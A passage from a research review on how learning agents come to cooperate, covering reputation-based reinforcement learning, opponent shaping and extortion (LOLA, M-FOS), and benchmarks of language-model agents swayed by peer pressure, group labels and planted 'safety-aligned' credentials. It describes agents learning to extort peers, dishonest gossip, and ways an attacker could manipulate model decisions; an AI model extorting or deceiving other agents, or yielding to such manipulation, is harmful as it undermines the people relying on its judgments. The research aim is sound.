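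They tested LR2 with 400 agents on a grid. Each agent chose one action per round and played it against all four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0, while the temptation payoff T and the sucker's payoff S varied. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used the snowdrift game, where the best action is the opposite of the partner's, and the stag hunt, where it is the same as the partner's. The table gives the percentage of cooperative actions after training. In the middle version, agents learned to rate each other and could see reputations, but β was 1.

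| Game | T, S | Past actions only | Reputation as information | LR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.1, −0.1 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.3, −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Snowdrift | 1.1, 0.1 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| Snowdrift | 1.3, 0.3 | 49 | 98 | 99 |
| Stag hunt | 0.9, −0.1 | 10 | 98 | 100 |
| Stag hunt | 0.7, −0.3 | 28 | 99 | 100 |

In five of the six cases, seeing reputations was almost as good as having them in the reward. The reputation reward made a large difference only in the harder prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect was stronger.

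The results in that game were also sensitive to the settings. With T = 1.3 and S = −0.33, cooperation fell from 98 per cent at β = 0.5 to 82 per cent at β = 0.6 and 15 per cent at β = 0.7. At β = 0.6, replacing a tenth of the agents with ones that ignored the reputation reward reduced cooperation to 35 per cent, and replacing three-tenths eliminated it. Giving each agent eight neighbours instead of four also reduced cooperation almost to zero.

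LR2's agents gave defectors reputations below 0.1 and cooperators much higher ones, about 0.75 even when the temptation was strong. This is close to image scoring. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned ratings with fixed rules at T = 1.3, image scoring produced 80 per cent cooperation, Simple Standing 52 per cent and Stern Judging none. If these tests used β = 0.6, learned ratings produced only about two percentage points more cooperation than image scoring, the best fixed rule.

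Stern Judging probably did badly because each agent had to treat all its neighbours alike. An agent with two good neighbours and two bad ones gets two good and two bad verdicts whether it cooperates or defects. Under image scoring, cooperation always gets four good verdicts. Chiva Gil's agents met one partner at a time and could respond to that partner's reputation, as Stern Judging requires.

### COOPER: learning both rules from the payoff

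Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents to learn an assessment rule without a reward for reputation. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps an assessment of every other agent, from −1 to 1, and shares these assessments with its neighbours in a social network. Three neural networks use them in turn:

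- The gossip module, ψ, combines the agent's assessments with its neighbours'.
- The policy, π, chooses an action based on the agent's observation, its assessment of its partner and an estimate of its own reputation.
- The direct-experience module, φ, updates the assessment of the partner using their last two encounters.

The assessments are explicit peer profiles, but nobody tells the agent what a high or low number means. COOPER trains all three networks with a single loss:

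loss = L_env + λ_conf · L_conf + λ_ent · L_ent.

The main term, L_env, is the average of

−A · log Pr(action | observation, φ(ψ(assessments), recent encounters)).

The advantage A measures how much better the results were than the agent had expected. When A is positive, training makes the action more likely. The action's probability depends on the output of φ, which depends on the output of ψ, so the same calculation adjusts the policy and both assessment modules. During play, the policy uses the assessment from before the encounter, but during training it uses the updated one, which already reflects what the partner did.

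The other two terms don't come from the environment's rewards, although Song and colleagues describe COOPER as learning entirely from those rewards. L_conf is a consensus term that penalises the gossip module for departing from the neighbours' average assessment, and L_ent is an entropy term meant to make the agent try a variety of actions. Neither rewards the agent for cooperating or for having a good reputation. Song and colleagues set the consensus weight to zero when all the agents were learning, so their description is nearly accurate for those experiments. When a single learner joined agents that already had an assessment rule, they set the weight to 0.5, which pulled the learner towards that rule.

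### COOPER among rule-based agents and among its own kind

Song and colleagues ran their experiments with groups of ten agents, paired at random in episodes of 50 steps, and averaged the results over six random seeds. The agents played either the donation game, usually with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, or the coin game that Eccles and colleagues had used.

In the first set of experiments, a single COOPER agent joined nine agents with fixed rules. These agents raised a partner's reputation by 0.25 when it cooperated, lowered it by 0.25 when it defected, and shared their assessments. Some played tit for tat but also refused to help partners with low reputations. The COOPER agent quickly learned to cooperate with them.

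Another group defected by default and cooperated only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5. Through direct encounters alone, the COOPER agent would have had to cooperate with each of these peers three times before getting any help, losing 0.9. Each pair met only about five times per episode, so the agent would then have earned 0.2 in each of the two remaining encounters, for a net loss of 0.5 per peer. Gossip made cooperation worthwhile, because helping one peer also improved the agent's reputation with others. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate, and the good assessments it shared led the rule-based agents to cooperate with one another too.

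In a mixed group, the COOPER agent gave different reputations to tit-for-tat players, conditional defectors and unconditional cooperators. It cooperated slightly less with the unconditional cooperators. An agent that maximizes only its own payoff would normally exploit them completely, but here that would have damaged its reputation with the others.

In the second set of experiments, called self-play, all the agents used COOPER and learned together from scratch. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.3, they cooperated 73 per cent of the time in a scale-free network, where a few agents have many connections and most have few. COOPER agents cooperated more than LR2 agents and agents trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, in every type of network that Song and colleagues tested, although the advantage was moderate in the coin game. The PPO agents ended up defecting in the donation game.

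Cooperation dropped considerably without the gossip assessment module and never emerged without the direct-experience module, because the agents then had nothing reliable to gossip about. Cooperation was also lower in larger groups given the same amount of training, at 40 per cent with 30 agents and 34 per cent with 60.

COOPER normally assumes that gossip is honest. When agents could misrepresent their assessments, cooperation fell from 73 to 47 per cent. Song and colleagues suggest keeping a trust score for each neighbour based on the accuracy of its past gossip, much as TRAVOS does with witnesses.

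### An assessment rule that ignores the partner

In fully connected networks, where everyone gossips with everyone, the agents learned a strange rule that tended to make them alternate between cooperating with a partner and defecting against it. An agent's assessment of its partner fell by about 1 when the agent cooperated and rose by about 1 when it defected. The agent cooperated if the assessment was above −0.3 and defected if it was below −0.6.

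Suppose two such agents start with assessments of 0. Both cooperate and earn 0.2, and both assessments fall to −1. They then defect and earn nothing, the assessments return to 0, and the cycle repeats. In this simplified version, an assessment reflects only the agent's own last move, so it contains no information about the partner's trustworthiness.

Song and colleagues argue that the rule is a Nash equilibrium. They show that a partner gains nothing by defecting once and then returning to the rule. But a partner that always defects does much better against an agent that follows the rule, as the payoffs in the table show.

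| Partner's behaviour | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defects in round 1 only | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Always defects | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The two-player version is therefore not an equilibrium. The full system also includes gossip and each agent's estimate of its own reputation, which might restrain a permanent defector, but Song and colleagues' argument doesn't include them. Agents in scale-free networks learned different rules. Those with few connections cooperated only some of the time after mutual cooperation, and always cooperated otherwise.

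### The dispute over reputation as a reward

Song and colleagues attribute COOPER's advantage over LR2 to a flaw in LR2's reward. With β = 0.5, an agent that loses 0.1 by cooperating with a defector receives a reward of −0.10 if its reputation is 1, but only −0.05 if its reputation is 0. A good reputation thus doubles the punishment, which could discourage cooperation early in training, when many agents still defect.

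But LR2 scales gains in the same way. The table shows the rewards for b = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

| Outcome | Payoff | Reward with P = 1 | Reward with P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Agent defects, peer cooperates | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Agent cooperates, peer defects | −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A good reputation therefore helps an agent if its average payoff is positive and hurts it if that payoff is negative. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of pb − c per round when its peers cooperate with probability p. The objection holds when p is below c/b, which is 0.2 in this game and 0.6 when c is 0.3. If untrained agents cooperate about half the time, a cooperator earns 0.15 per round in the easier game but loses 0.05 in the harder one. This fits Song and colleagues' report that LR2 struggled in harder dilemmas, which is why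 they used c = 0.1 for their main comparison. LR2 succeeded in the harder prisoner's dilemma that Ren and colleagues used, where a cooperator breaks even when only 23 per cent of its peers cooperate.

The flaw also seems easy to repair by adding c to every payoff before multiplying by the reputation term. This would leave the underlying game unchanged, and no payoff would be negative, so a better reputation could never reduce an agent's reward.

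The comparison may have been unfair to LR2. Ren and colleagues defined reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, so with β = 0.5 an agent always keeps at least half its payoff. Song and colleagues used assessments from −1 to 1 and put the average into LR2's formula without mentioning rescaling. An agent with the worst reputation would then always receive zero reward. A loss of 0.1 would count as 0 at the worst reputation and as −0.1 at the best, which doubles the effect that Song and colleagues criticise. The wider scale would also double the penalty for successful defectors, so it isn't clear whether the change hurt LR2 overall.

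Other researchers still let agents' reputations affect their rewards. Wu and Silva (2026) do this in *Gossip Agents*, where agents judge their peers by a fixed assessment rule. The agents form opinions of the peers they see, then average them with the opinions of agents within a certain distance. Varying this distance from zero to the whole population affected cooperation in both a prisoner's dilemma and Harvest, the apple-collecting game. In Harvest, sharing opinions also increased the points collected and made the agents' behaviour more peaceful and sustainable.

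*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses only the payoffs of the donation game. Its agent learns explicit models of how its peers respond to reputations, and uses them to calculate how a donation now will affect later donations to itself. Suppose donating one more unit raises its reputation by 0.5, and each unit of reputation brings 0.8 units of donations in return. With b = 3 and c = 1, the extra donation is worth 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.2, so the agent should make it. The agent can make the same calculation for its gossip, which affects how its peers treat one another and eventually how they treat the agent.

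Among peers that used versions of Stern Judging and Simple Standing, this agent earned 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation. Whenever the best action depended on the partner's reputation, LR2 and three standard learning methods failed and treated every partner alike. In this setting, payoffs were enough to train an agent that could trace the effects of its actions through a model of its peers. But the peers had fixed policies and already had an effective assessment rule, so the agent didn't have to agree on one with other learners.

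## Inferring a partner during play (2018–2026)

The peers in Lin and colleagues' experiment had fixed policies, so what the agent learned about them stayed true. When a peer is also learning, its past actions may reflect a policy it no longer uses.

A model can fit the whole record and still be of little use once the peer changes. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) proved that this can happen when the agent's own choices affect what it observes. Two kinds of peer may behave identically under the agent's current actions but require different replies later. A model that ignores the difference can predict the record better than one that keeps it, and then adapt worse. The paper's method learns its list of types during play and updates its beliefs about each peer after every observation. In twelve small games, it lost less than the other methods tested after opponents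 switched behaviour.

Such a method reacts to changes in a peer. Another line of work began with agents that try to cause those changes.

### LOLA: shaping how a peer learns

A naive learner treats its peers as fixed parts of its environment, and two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a method in which each agent anticipates its peer's next learning step.

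Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent's and the peer's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here Δθ₂ is the step a naive peer would take to increase its own return, and η is the peer's learning rate. The step's size and direction depend on θ₁, because the agent's behaviour determines which changes increase the peer's return. The agent differentiates through the step to calculate how a small change in its own policy would change what the peer learns.

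A simplified example uses the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, so that mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0. Suppose the peer cooperates in a fraction q of rounds. The agent answers each cooperation by cooperating in the next round with probability t, and answers each defection by defecting. Over a long game, the average payoffs per round are

agent: q(2 − t)
peer: q(2t − 1).

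If q is 0.5 and t is 0.4, a naive agent will reduce t, because returning favours lowers its payoff by 0.5 per unit of t. The peer meanwhile learns to cooperate less, because 2t − 1 is negative. A LOLA agent also takes into account that each unit of t adds 2η to the peer's next change in q, and that each unit of q raises the agent's payoff by 2 − t, or 1.6. With η = 0.2, this effect adds 2 × 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64 per unit of t, which is more than the 0.5 loss, so the agent increases t.

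Foerster and colleagues used the same game but subtracted 2 from every payoff. With the 2 added back, pairs of naive learners averaged 0.02 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94. The LOLA agents played tit for tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the naive learners.

The agent has to know the peer's payoffs, parameters and learning rule to calculate Δθ₂ exactly. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the peer's policy from its behaviour. In Coins, about 60 per cent of the coins these agents picked up were their own colour, compared with about 80 per cent for agents that could read the peer's parameters. Picking up coins at random would give 50 per cent.

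Both versions still assumed that the peer was a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained update rules that anticipate each other correctly. These rules worked over a wider range of learning rates and earned nearly the highest possible total in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did not find tit for tat. Willi and colleagues also proved that such rules can still move away from stable solutions in some games, a problem that researchers had blamed on LOLA's false assumption.

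### Extortion

In the example above, the peer profits from cooperating whenever t is greater than 0.5, so the agent doesn't have to return every favour. At t = 1 the agent is playing tit for tat, and both players earn 1 once the peer cooperates fully. At t = 0.8 the agent earns 1.2 and the peer 0.6. The peer can see that the split is unfair, but cooperating less would reduce its own earnings.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, called this kind of strategy extortion. An extortioner holds its gain over mutual defection at a fixed multiple of the peer's gain, whatever the peer does:

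extortioner's score − P = χ · (peer's score − P), with χ > 1,

where P is the payoff from mutual defection. At t = 0.8 the extortion factor χ is 2. With the payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and a factor of 3, Press and Dyson calculated that the extortioner can earn up to 3.73 and leaves the peer 1.91. They simulated peers that changed their strategies in small steps to raise their own scores, and every one of them ended up giving the extortioner its highest possible score.

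A peer can resist by refusing to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Refusing lowers both players' payoffs, and it works only if the extortioner can change its strategy. Against a fixed extortioner, the peer's best response is to cooperate.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which learned to extort a peer without knowing the peer's learning rule. M-FOS treats the peer's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move chooses a policy for the next episode. The table gives average scores per round, with 2 added as before.

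| Agent | Peer | Agent's score | Peer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The naive learner would have done better against M-FOS by always defecting. M-FOS played tit for tat until the learner had become cooperative, then switched repeatedly between extortion and defection, faster than the learner could adjust. The result against LOLA depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues tried two training methods and reported the better score for each pairing. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA both scored about 1.

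### When two extortioners meet

M-FOS agents cooperated with each other after training with naive learners at first and increasingly with other M-FOS agents. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) argued that this order might matter because playing naive learners teaches an agent to extort. When two extortioners then play each other, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating more.

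Under the simplified strategies, if two agents with t = 0.8 both cooperate in the first round, each earns a total of 5 points on average. Cooperation eventually ends because each sometimes fails to return a favour and neither forgives a defection. If one agent raises t to 0.9, its own average total rises to 6.1 and the other's to 7.1, so it gains by being more generous, even though the other gains more. If both raise t to 0.9, each earns 10 on average.

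Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained in a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents while still extorting the naive ones. A group of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. LOLA works without a mixed group because each agent imagines its peer taking naive learning steps from the peer's current policy. The agents cooperate when they imagine only a few steps, because the imagined peer still resembles the real one, which is an extortioner. After many steps, the imagined peer resembles a naive learner, so each agent tries to extort the other and both do badly.

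This explanation still depended on two kinds of learner. Naive learners changed their weights after each batch of episodes, while learning-aware agents observed many episodes before changing theirs.

### Training one kind of learner in a mixed pool

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this division. They trained small recurrent networks to play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds, with the payoffs of the donation game at b = 2 and c = 1. Each network read the full history of the current game. It played half of its games against another learner and half against a random strategy. That strategy had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The experimenters drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and never told the learner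 which kind of partner it had.

The learner therefore had to infer the peer's behaviour from the current history without updating its weights, a process called in-context inference. This resembles inference over a list of types, but the network had no list and no explicit instruction to estimate anything.

Weis and colleagues trained some learners with A2C, a standard method. Like COOPER's training, A2C makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the agent predicted.

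They trained others with a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), which starts from a network that predicts how a game will continue. It forecasts the peer's moves, the rewards and the agent's own actions. Weis and colleagues first trained it on 200,000 games between random strategies. To choose an action, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each option, and averages the simulated rewards to get an estimated value Q. It then reweights its own predicted action probabilities p:

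π(a | H) ∝ p(a | H) · exp(βQ(H, a)),

where H is the history and β sets how strongly the values count. Suppose the network predicts that the agent will cooperate with probability 0.5, and the simulations put cooperation 10 points ahead. At β = 0.1, the probability of cooperating rises to 0.73. Weis and colleagues report using β = 0.01, which would raise it only to 0.52. That seems too small to explain how much their agents changed, unless they scaled the values differently.

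After playing 20,000 new games with the reweighted policy, the agent trains a fresh network on all the games so far. This network learns to predict the improved behaviour, and the next round of reweighting starts from it. Weis and colleagues repeated this 30 times. They took the idea from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. They proved that, under certain continuity assumptions, the process has at least one resting point, where small changes to the network no longer improve its predictions, but the proof doesn't establish that agents cooperate there.

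In the experiments, however, both PPI and A2C learners came to cooperate with other learners. They learned only from the game's payoffs, without added rewards for reputation, fairness or trust.

The learners are unlikely to have just carried over a habit of cooperating from their games against the random strategies. Over a long game, always cooperating earns more than always defecting only if the peer cooperates at least 50 percentage points more often with a cooperator than with a defector. Only about 7 per cent of the random strategies do, so a learner choosing between the two would do better to defect against most of the pool.

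### From best responses to cooperation

To test their explanation in stages, Weis and colleagues first trained a PPI agent against random strategies only, then observed it play against several specific strategies. In each game, the agent inferred how its peer behaved and moved to the best response within the 100 rounds. Training against a diverse pool had taught the network to adapt without further weight changes.

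They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new PPI agent against it. The frozen agent could no longer learn between games, but it still adapted within each one. The new agent learned to extort it by making cooperation the frozen agent's best response while keeping the larger share of the rewards.

The new PPI agent earned about 0.9, slightly less than the 1 it would have earned from full mutual cooperation. An A2C agent trained against a frozen A2C agent earned about 1.25. Weis and colleagues could not tell whether the frozen PPI agent was harder to exploit or the A2C agent had found a better way to exploit its target. The A2C agent behaved irregularly, which suggests that its strategy relied on particular weaknesses of the frozen network.

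In the third stage, two agents that had learned to extort played each other, and both continued to learn. During each game, they pushed each other to cooperate more. Weight updates between games then reinforced this change, until the PPI agents cooperated. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

In the mixed pool, all these steps can happen together. The random strategies keep every learner adapting within a game, which lets other learners influence its behavior. Each learner thus acts as Meulemans and colleagues' naive learner within a game and as their learning-aware agent over many games. Weis and colleagues examined both kinds of learner partway through mixed training. When two learners played each other, they tried to extort each other early in the game and cooperated more later. When the agents identified a partner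 as a fixed strategy unlike tit for tat, they mostly defected.

### The mixed-pool and identity ablations

In their first ablation, Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies to see whether the result depended on them. Each learner then played only another learner, and both PPI and A2C agents ended up in mutual defection.

For this test, Weis and colleagues also replaced the games in PPI's first round of training with ones in which both players acted completely at random. A network trained on such games would learn that a peer's moves don't depend on the agent's, and if they don't, defecting is always best. The A2C agents had no such initial training, so their result is clearer evidence that the pool matters.

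The second ablation kept the pool but told each learner at the start of the game whom it was facing. A learner facing a random strategy received that strategy's probabilities of cooperating and defecting in all five situations, while a learner facing another learner received a list of zeros. These learners also ended up defecting against each other.

With this information, an agent can choose a good response to a random strategy before the first move, so it has little reason to learn to infer one from the history. The zeros also let it recognise games against other learners and use a separate policy for them. Those games then resemble the first ablation, in which learners trained only against each other. An agent that doesn't adapt during a game can't be extorted, so the pressure that led to cooperation disappears.

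Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, also found evidence that networks infer more about a partner when they can use the information. Their agents learned a cooperative cooking game from the task's reward alone. Partners differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup, and the agent decided which job its partner did. After an agent had trained with varied partners, a simple linear model could estimate a new partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. The estimates were much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same partners but couldn't assign the jobs.

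In the identity ablation, the experimenters gave agents their peer's identity before the game began, and this label never changed. An agent that builds a profile has to infer it from the interaction history and can revise it whenever the peer behaves differently. It would still be adapting during the game, so another learner could still influence it. The same applies to the written profiles that some language-model agents now make of their peers. The ablation is therefore not evidence that explicit peer profiles prevent cooperation. Weis and colleagues did not test whether a profile helps or harms cooperation, which would require keeping the mixed pool, withholding all labels, and comparing agents that act directly on the history with agents that first summarise it.

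Their learners came to cooperate without a separate profile. But this cooperation depends on a peer's ability to respond, not on its trustworthiness, so they still have an incentive to exploit a peer that always cooperates.

### One game and a restricted pool

Weis and colleagues tested only the two-player prisoner's dilemma, and the fixed strategies in their pool remembered a single round. None of these strategies could cooperate for 50 rounds and then betray the agent, a kind of deception that is hard to detect from past behavior. The learners also received an accurate record of every move and never had to judge whether a peer was incompetent or dishonest.

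The fixed length of the games may become a problem for more capable learners. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds were enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A larger model might count the rounds and reason backwards from the last one, as in the chain-store puzzle.

Other training methods provide some evidence from more complicated settings. Meulemans and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in a two-player version of Cleanup after training that included both naive and learning-aware agents. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) showed that language-model agents can influence how a peer learns in repeated games, sometimes to exploit it and sometimes to benefit both.

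Weis and colleagues expect their approach to extend to large language models, which already adapt to their input and have been trained on many kinds of behaviour. Their experiments didn't include language models, so the results don't show whether such a model would use a peer's record in this way.

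## Language-model agents that follow the group instead of the record (2025–2026)

Weis and colleagues' small networks could only cooperate or defect, but a language model can also give reasons. Developers often combine several models in a team, where each one answers a question, reads the others' answers and arguments, and revises its own answer. A model can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. An agent that can't solve a problem alone may fail to spot the flaw in a peer's argument, and then it has to rely on information about the peer.

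*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities* (Ko et al., 2026) studied an agent that decides on behalf of a group. The agent became less accurate when it faced more adversarial peers, more capable ones, or longer arguments. Depending on the context, appeals to credibility or logic could sway it further. A record of which peers had been right before might protect such an agent, but only if the agent uses it sensibly.

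### KAIROS: a quiz with a history

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) built the KAIROS benchmark in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* to test how a peer's history affects a model. The model first answers about 3,000 multiple-choice questions alone. It then sees each question again as part of a quiz with three to six peers. The prompt contains four earlier rounds, including the answers from the model and its peers, followed by the peers' answers to the current question.

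The researchers wrote the peers' answers instead of using real models. They fitted these answers to what the tested model had said on its own, and chose each peer's behaviour in the new round at random from three options.

| Peer's behaviour | If the model was right alone | If the model was wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeats the right answer | Repeats the same wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Gives the most plausible wrong answer | Gives a different plausible wrong answer |
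| Easy opposition | Gives the least plausible wrong answer | Gives the right answer |

Two measures describe the result. Resistance, R, is the share of right answers that the model keeps when it sees its peers, and utility, U, is the share of wrong answers that it corrects. If the model is right on a fraction c of the questions alone, then

accuracy with peers = cR + (1 − c)U.

A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and changes a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones loses 12 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to correct 30 per cent of its errors to offset the loss. The models usually lost more right answers than they gained.

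Song, Pala and colleagues tested five small models, namely Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion. The table shows how the largest model responded to peers that had never agreed with it in earlier rounds and to peers that always had.

| Peers in the new round | Measure | Never agreed before | Always agreed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Resistance | 95.4% | 99.2% |
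| Hard opposition | Resistance | 67.5% | 54.0% |
| Easy opposition | Resistance | 73.6% | 51.2% |
| Support | Utility | 9.2% | 2.9% |
| Easy opposition | Utility | 67.1% | 72.5% |

When peers that had always agreed with the model contradicted it, it gave up almost half of its right answers, even when the peers proposed the least plausible alternative. Their past agreement also made it a little more likely to accept a correction, but this gain was much smaller than the loss.

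### Agreement is not accuracy

Song, Pala and colleagues define a peer's "trust level" as the share of earlier rounds in which it agreed with the model. But a peer that always agrees with the model is right only as often as the model is. The smallest Qwen model, working alone, got 40 per cent of the reasoning questions right, so on such questions a peer that always agreed with it would also be right 40 per cent of the time, while one that never agreed could be right up to 60 per cent of the time. The history doesn't include the correct answers, so the model can't easily tell which peers were right.

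The history also doesn't help predict the peers' behaviour in the new round, because the researchers chose that behaviour independently of it. By their description, all the peers in a question share one trust level, so the model can't use the record to pick out the best of them. An ideal agent would ignore past agreement in this quiz. KAIROS shows that familiarity can mislead a model, but it can't show whether the model would make good use of a record of who had been right.

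The version published in 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, calls the effect of the history "rapport" and reports that larger models resist their peers better than smaller models do.

### What prompting and training achieved

Song, Pala and colleagues tried several ways to make the models more robust. One prompt encouraged the model to be confident and question its peers, and another asked it to reflect on its first answer and revise it. They also used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, and a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones. The table gives average accuracy over the five models and nine question sets, calculated from the results for each set.

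| Method | Alone | With peers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 55.0% | 51.2% | −3.8 |
| Prompt to be confident | 59.9% | 52.4% | −7.5 |
| Prompt to reflect | 55.0% | 48.2% | −6.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.2% | 44.2% | −9.0 |
| GRPO without peers in training | 67.0% | 56.7% | −10.3 |
| GRPO with peers in training | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 |

The confident prompt made the models better at answering alone but had almost no effect once they saw their peers' answers. Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught them to copy their peers. After fine-tuning, one Llama model corrected 94.5 per cent of its errors when peers gave the right answer, up from 44.1 per cent. But fine-tuned models could do worse than before when peers gave a plausible wrong answer.

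Both GRPO versions in the table used only outcome reward. Adding peers to the training questions lowered the models' scores by about a point when they worked alone and raised them by four when they worked with peers. The researchers also tried an auxiliary reward for a model debating with itself in several voices, but it did not help. Training with outcome reward improved the models' answers when peers were present, but it is unlikely to have taught them to use a peer's record, because the training histories were built in the same way as the test histories and contained little useful information.

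### Group labels and credentials

A model may also judge a peer by its label in the prompt. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, along with the answers of seven peers who all chose the same wrong option. They measured conformity as the share of trials in which a model switched from its own answer to that option.

The models conformed in 13.3 per cent of trials when their peers were unlabelled. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, conformed in 40.8 per cent, and no other model exceeded 16.9 per cent. Soffer and colleagues then told each model which group it belonged to and labelled every peer as a member of the same group or a different one.

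| Groups | Wrong peers from the model's own group | Wrong peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green, with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

The meaningless colours had the largest effect. The increase for a model's own family and the decrease for humans were not statistically significant relative to the unlabelled rate. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training may have made models defer to people, or that the models may already have treated the unlabelled peers as human.

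Every majority in this experiment was wrong, so lower conformity towards the other group looks like an improvement. But the models were discounting peers because of their colour, and might discount them just as much when they were right. The experiment also gave the models no record to consult. Zhou and colleagues did give their models a record, and ran tests that swapped the peers' identities or made every peer wrong.

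In another experiment, one peer broke with the majority and gave the right answer. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a single such ally reduced people's conformity from about 32 per cent to 5.5 per cent. When the majority came from a model's own group, however, a correct peer from the same group left conformity almost unchanged at 16.4 per cent, and one from the other group raised it to 21.4 per cent. Hearing the right answer from an outsider apparently pushed the models towards their own group's wrong answer.

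Credentials had a similar effect. Conformity rose to 19.6 per cent when the prompt described the peers who were wrong as "safety-aligned" and fell to 6.2 per cent when it described them as lacking that status. The models could not check either description, so an attacker who controls the labels could exploit this. The differences between groups also remained when the peers had credentials.

All these results come from models that answered without reasoning first. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to reason before answering, conformity to unlabelled peers halved to 6.7 per cent, and most of the group effects became too small to detect. The strongest current models normally reason before they answer, so labels may affect them less than they did in these results.

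### What peers say and what they think

An agent that builds a record also has to decide which of a peer's statements to include. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran four copies of a model on 480 workplace decisions, such as whether a bank should approve a suspicious transfer. Each copy first decided alone whether to proceed, block the action or send it for review. It then read comments attributed to its peers, which hinted at a wrong option without stating a vote, and decided again.

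Accuracy fell for all nine models tested. Qwen-2.5-7B's fell the most, from 77.0 to 29.2 per cent. The models also estimated the others' private decisions and were wrong in 56 to 77 per cent of cases, while random guesses among three options would be wrong in 67 per cent. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues instead showed Qwen-2.5-7B the other copies' actual private decisions, its accuracy returned to 77.1 per cent.

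The recovery doesn't prove that the model had corrected a false belief about its colleagues, because their private decisions were also mostly right and the model could have copied them. But the result suggests that a peer's record should consist of answers it gave before hearing from the others. If three peers repeat what a fourth has said, counting all four answers as independent judgments gives one opinion too much weight.

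### Keeping the record outside the model

Instead of asking a model to interpret its peers' history, designers can have a separate system keep the scores. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, gave every agent in a team a score S, which starts at 0.5. Each question then goes through four steps:

1. The agents answer, exchange messages and revise their answers.
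2. A coordinator, which is also a language model, reads the answers and the scores and writes the team's final answer.
3. A judge, normally the stronger model GPT-4o mini, gives that answer a reward r between −1 and 1. It also reads the messages and estimates each agent's contribution C to the answer.
4. The system updates each agent's score.

The update is

S ← S(1 + ηCr),

where η is a learning rate. Agents that contributed to a good answer gain credibility, and agents that contributed to a bad one lose it. The agents never see their contributions, which makes the system harder to game but also means that the estimates can't help them resist one another during the discussion.

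If the agents don't communicate, the system can calculate each agent's contribution without a judge. It measures how much the reward changes when it adds the agent's answer to each possible combination of the others' answers, then takes a weighted average of these changes, called the Shapley value. This is impractical when agents communicate, because removing one could change what all the others say.

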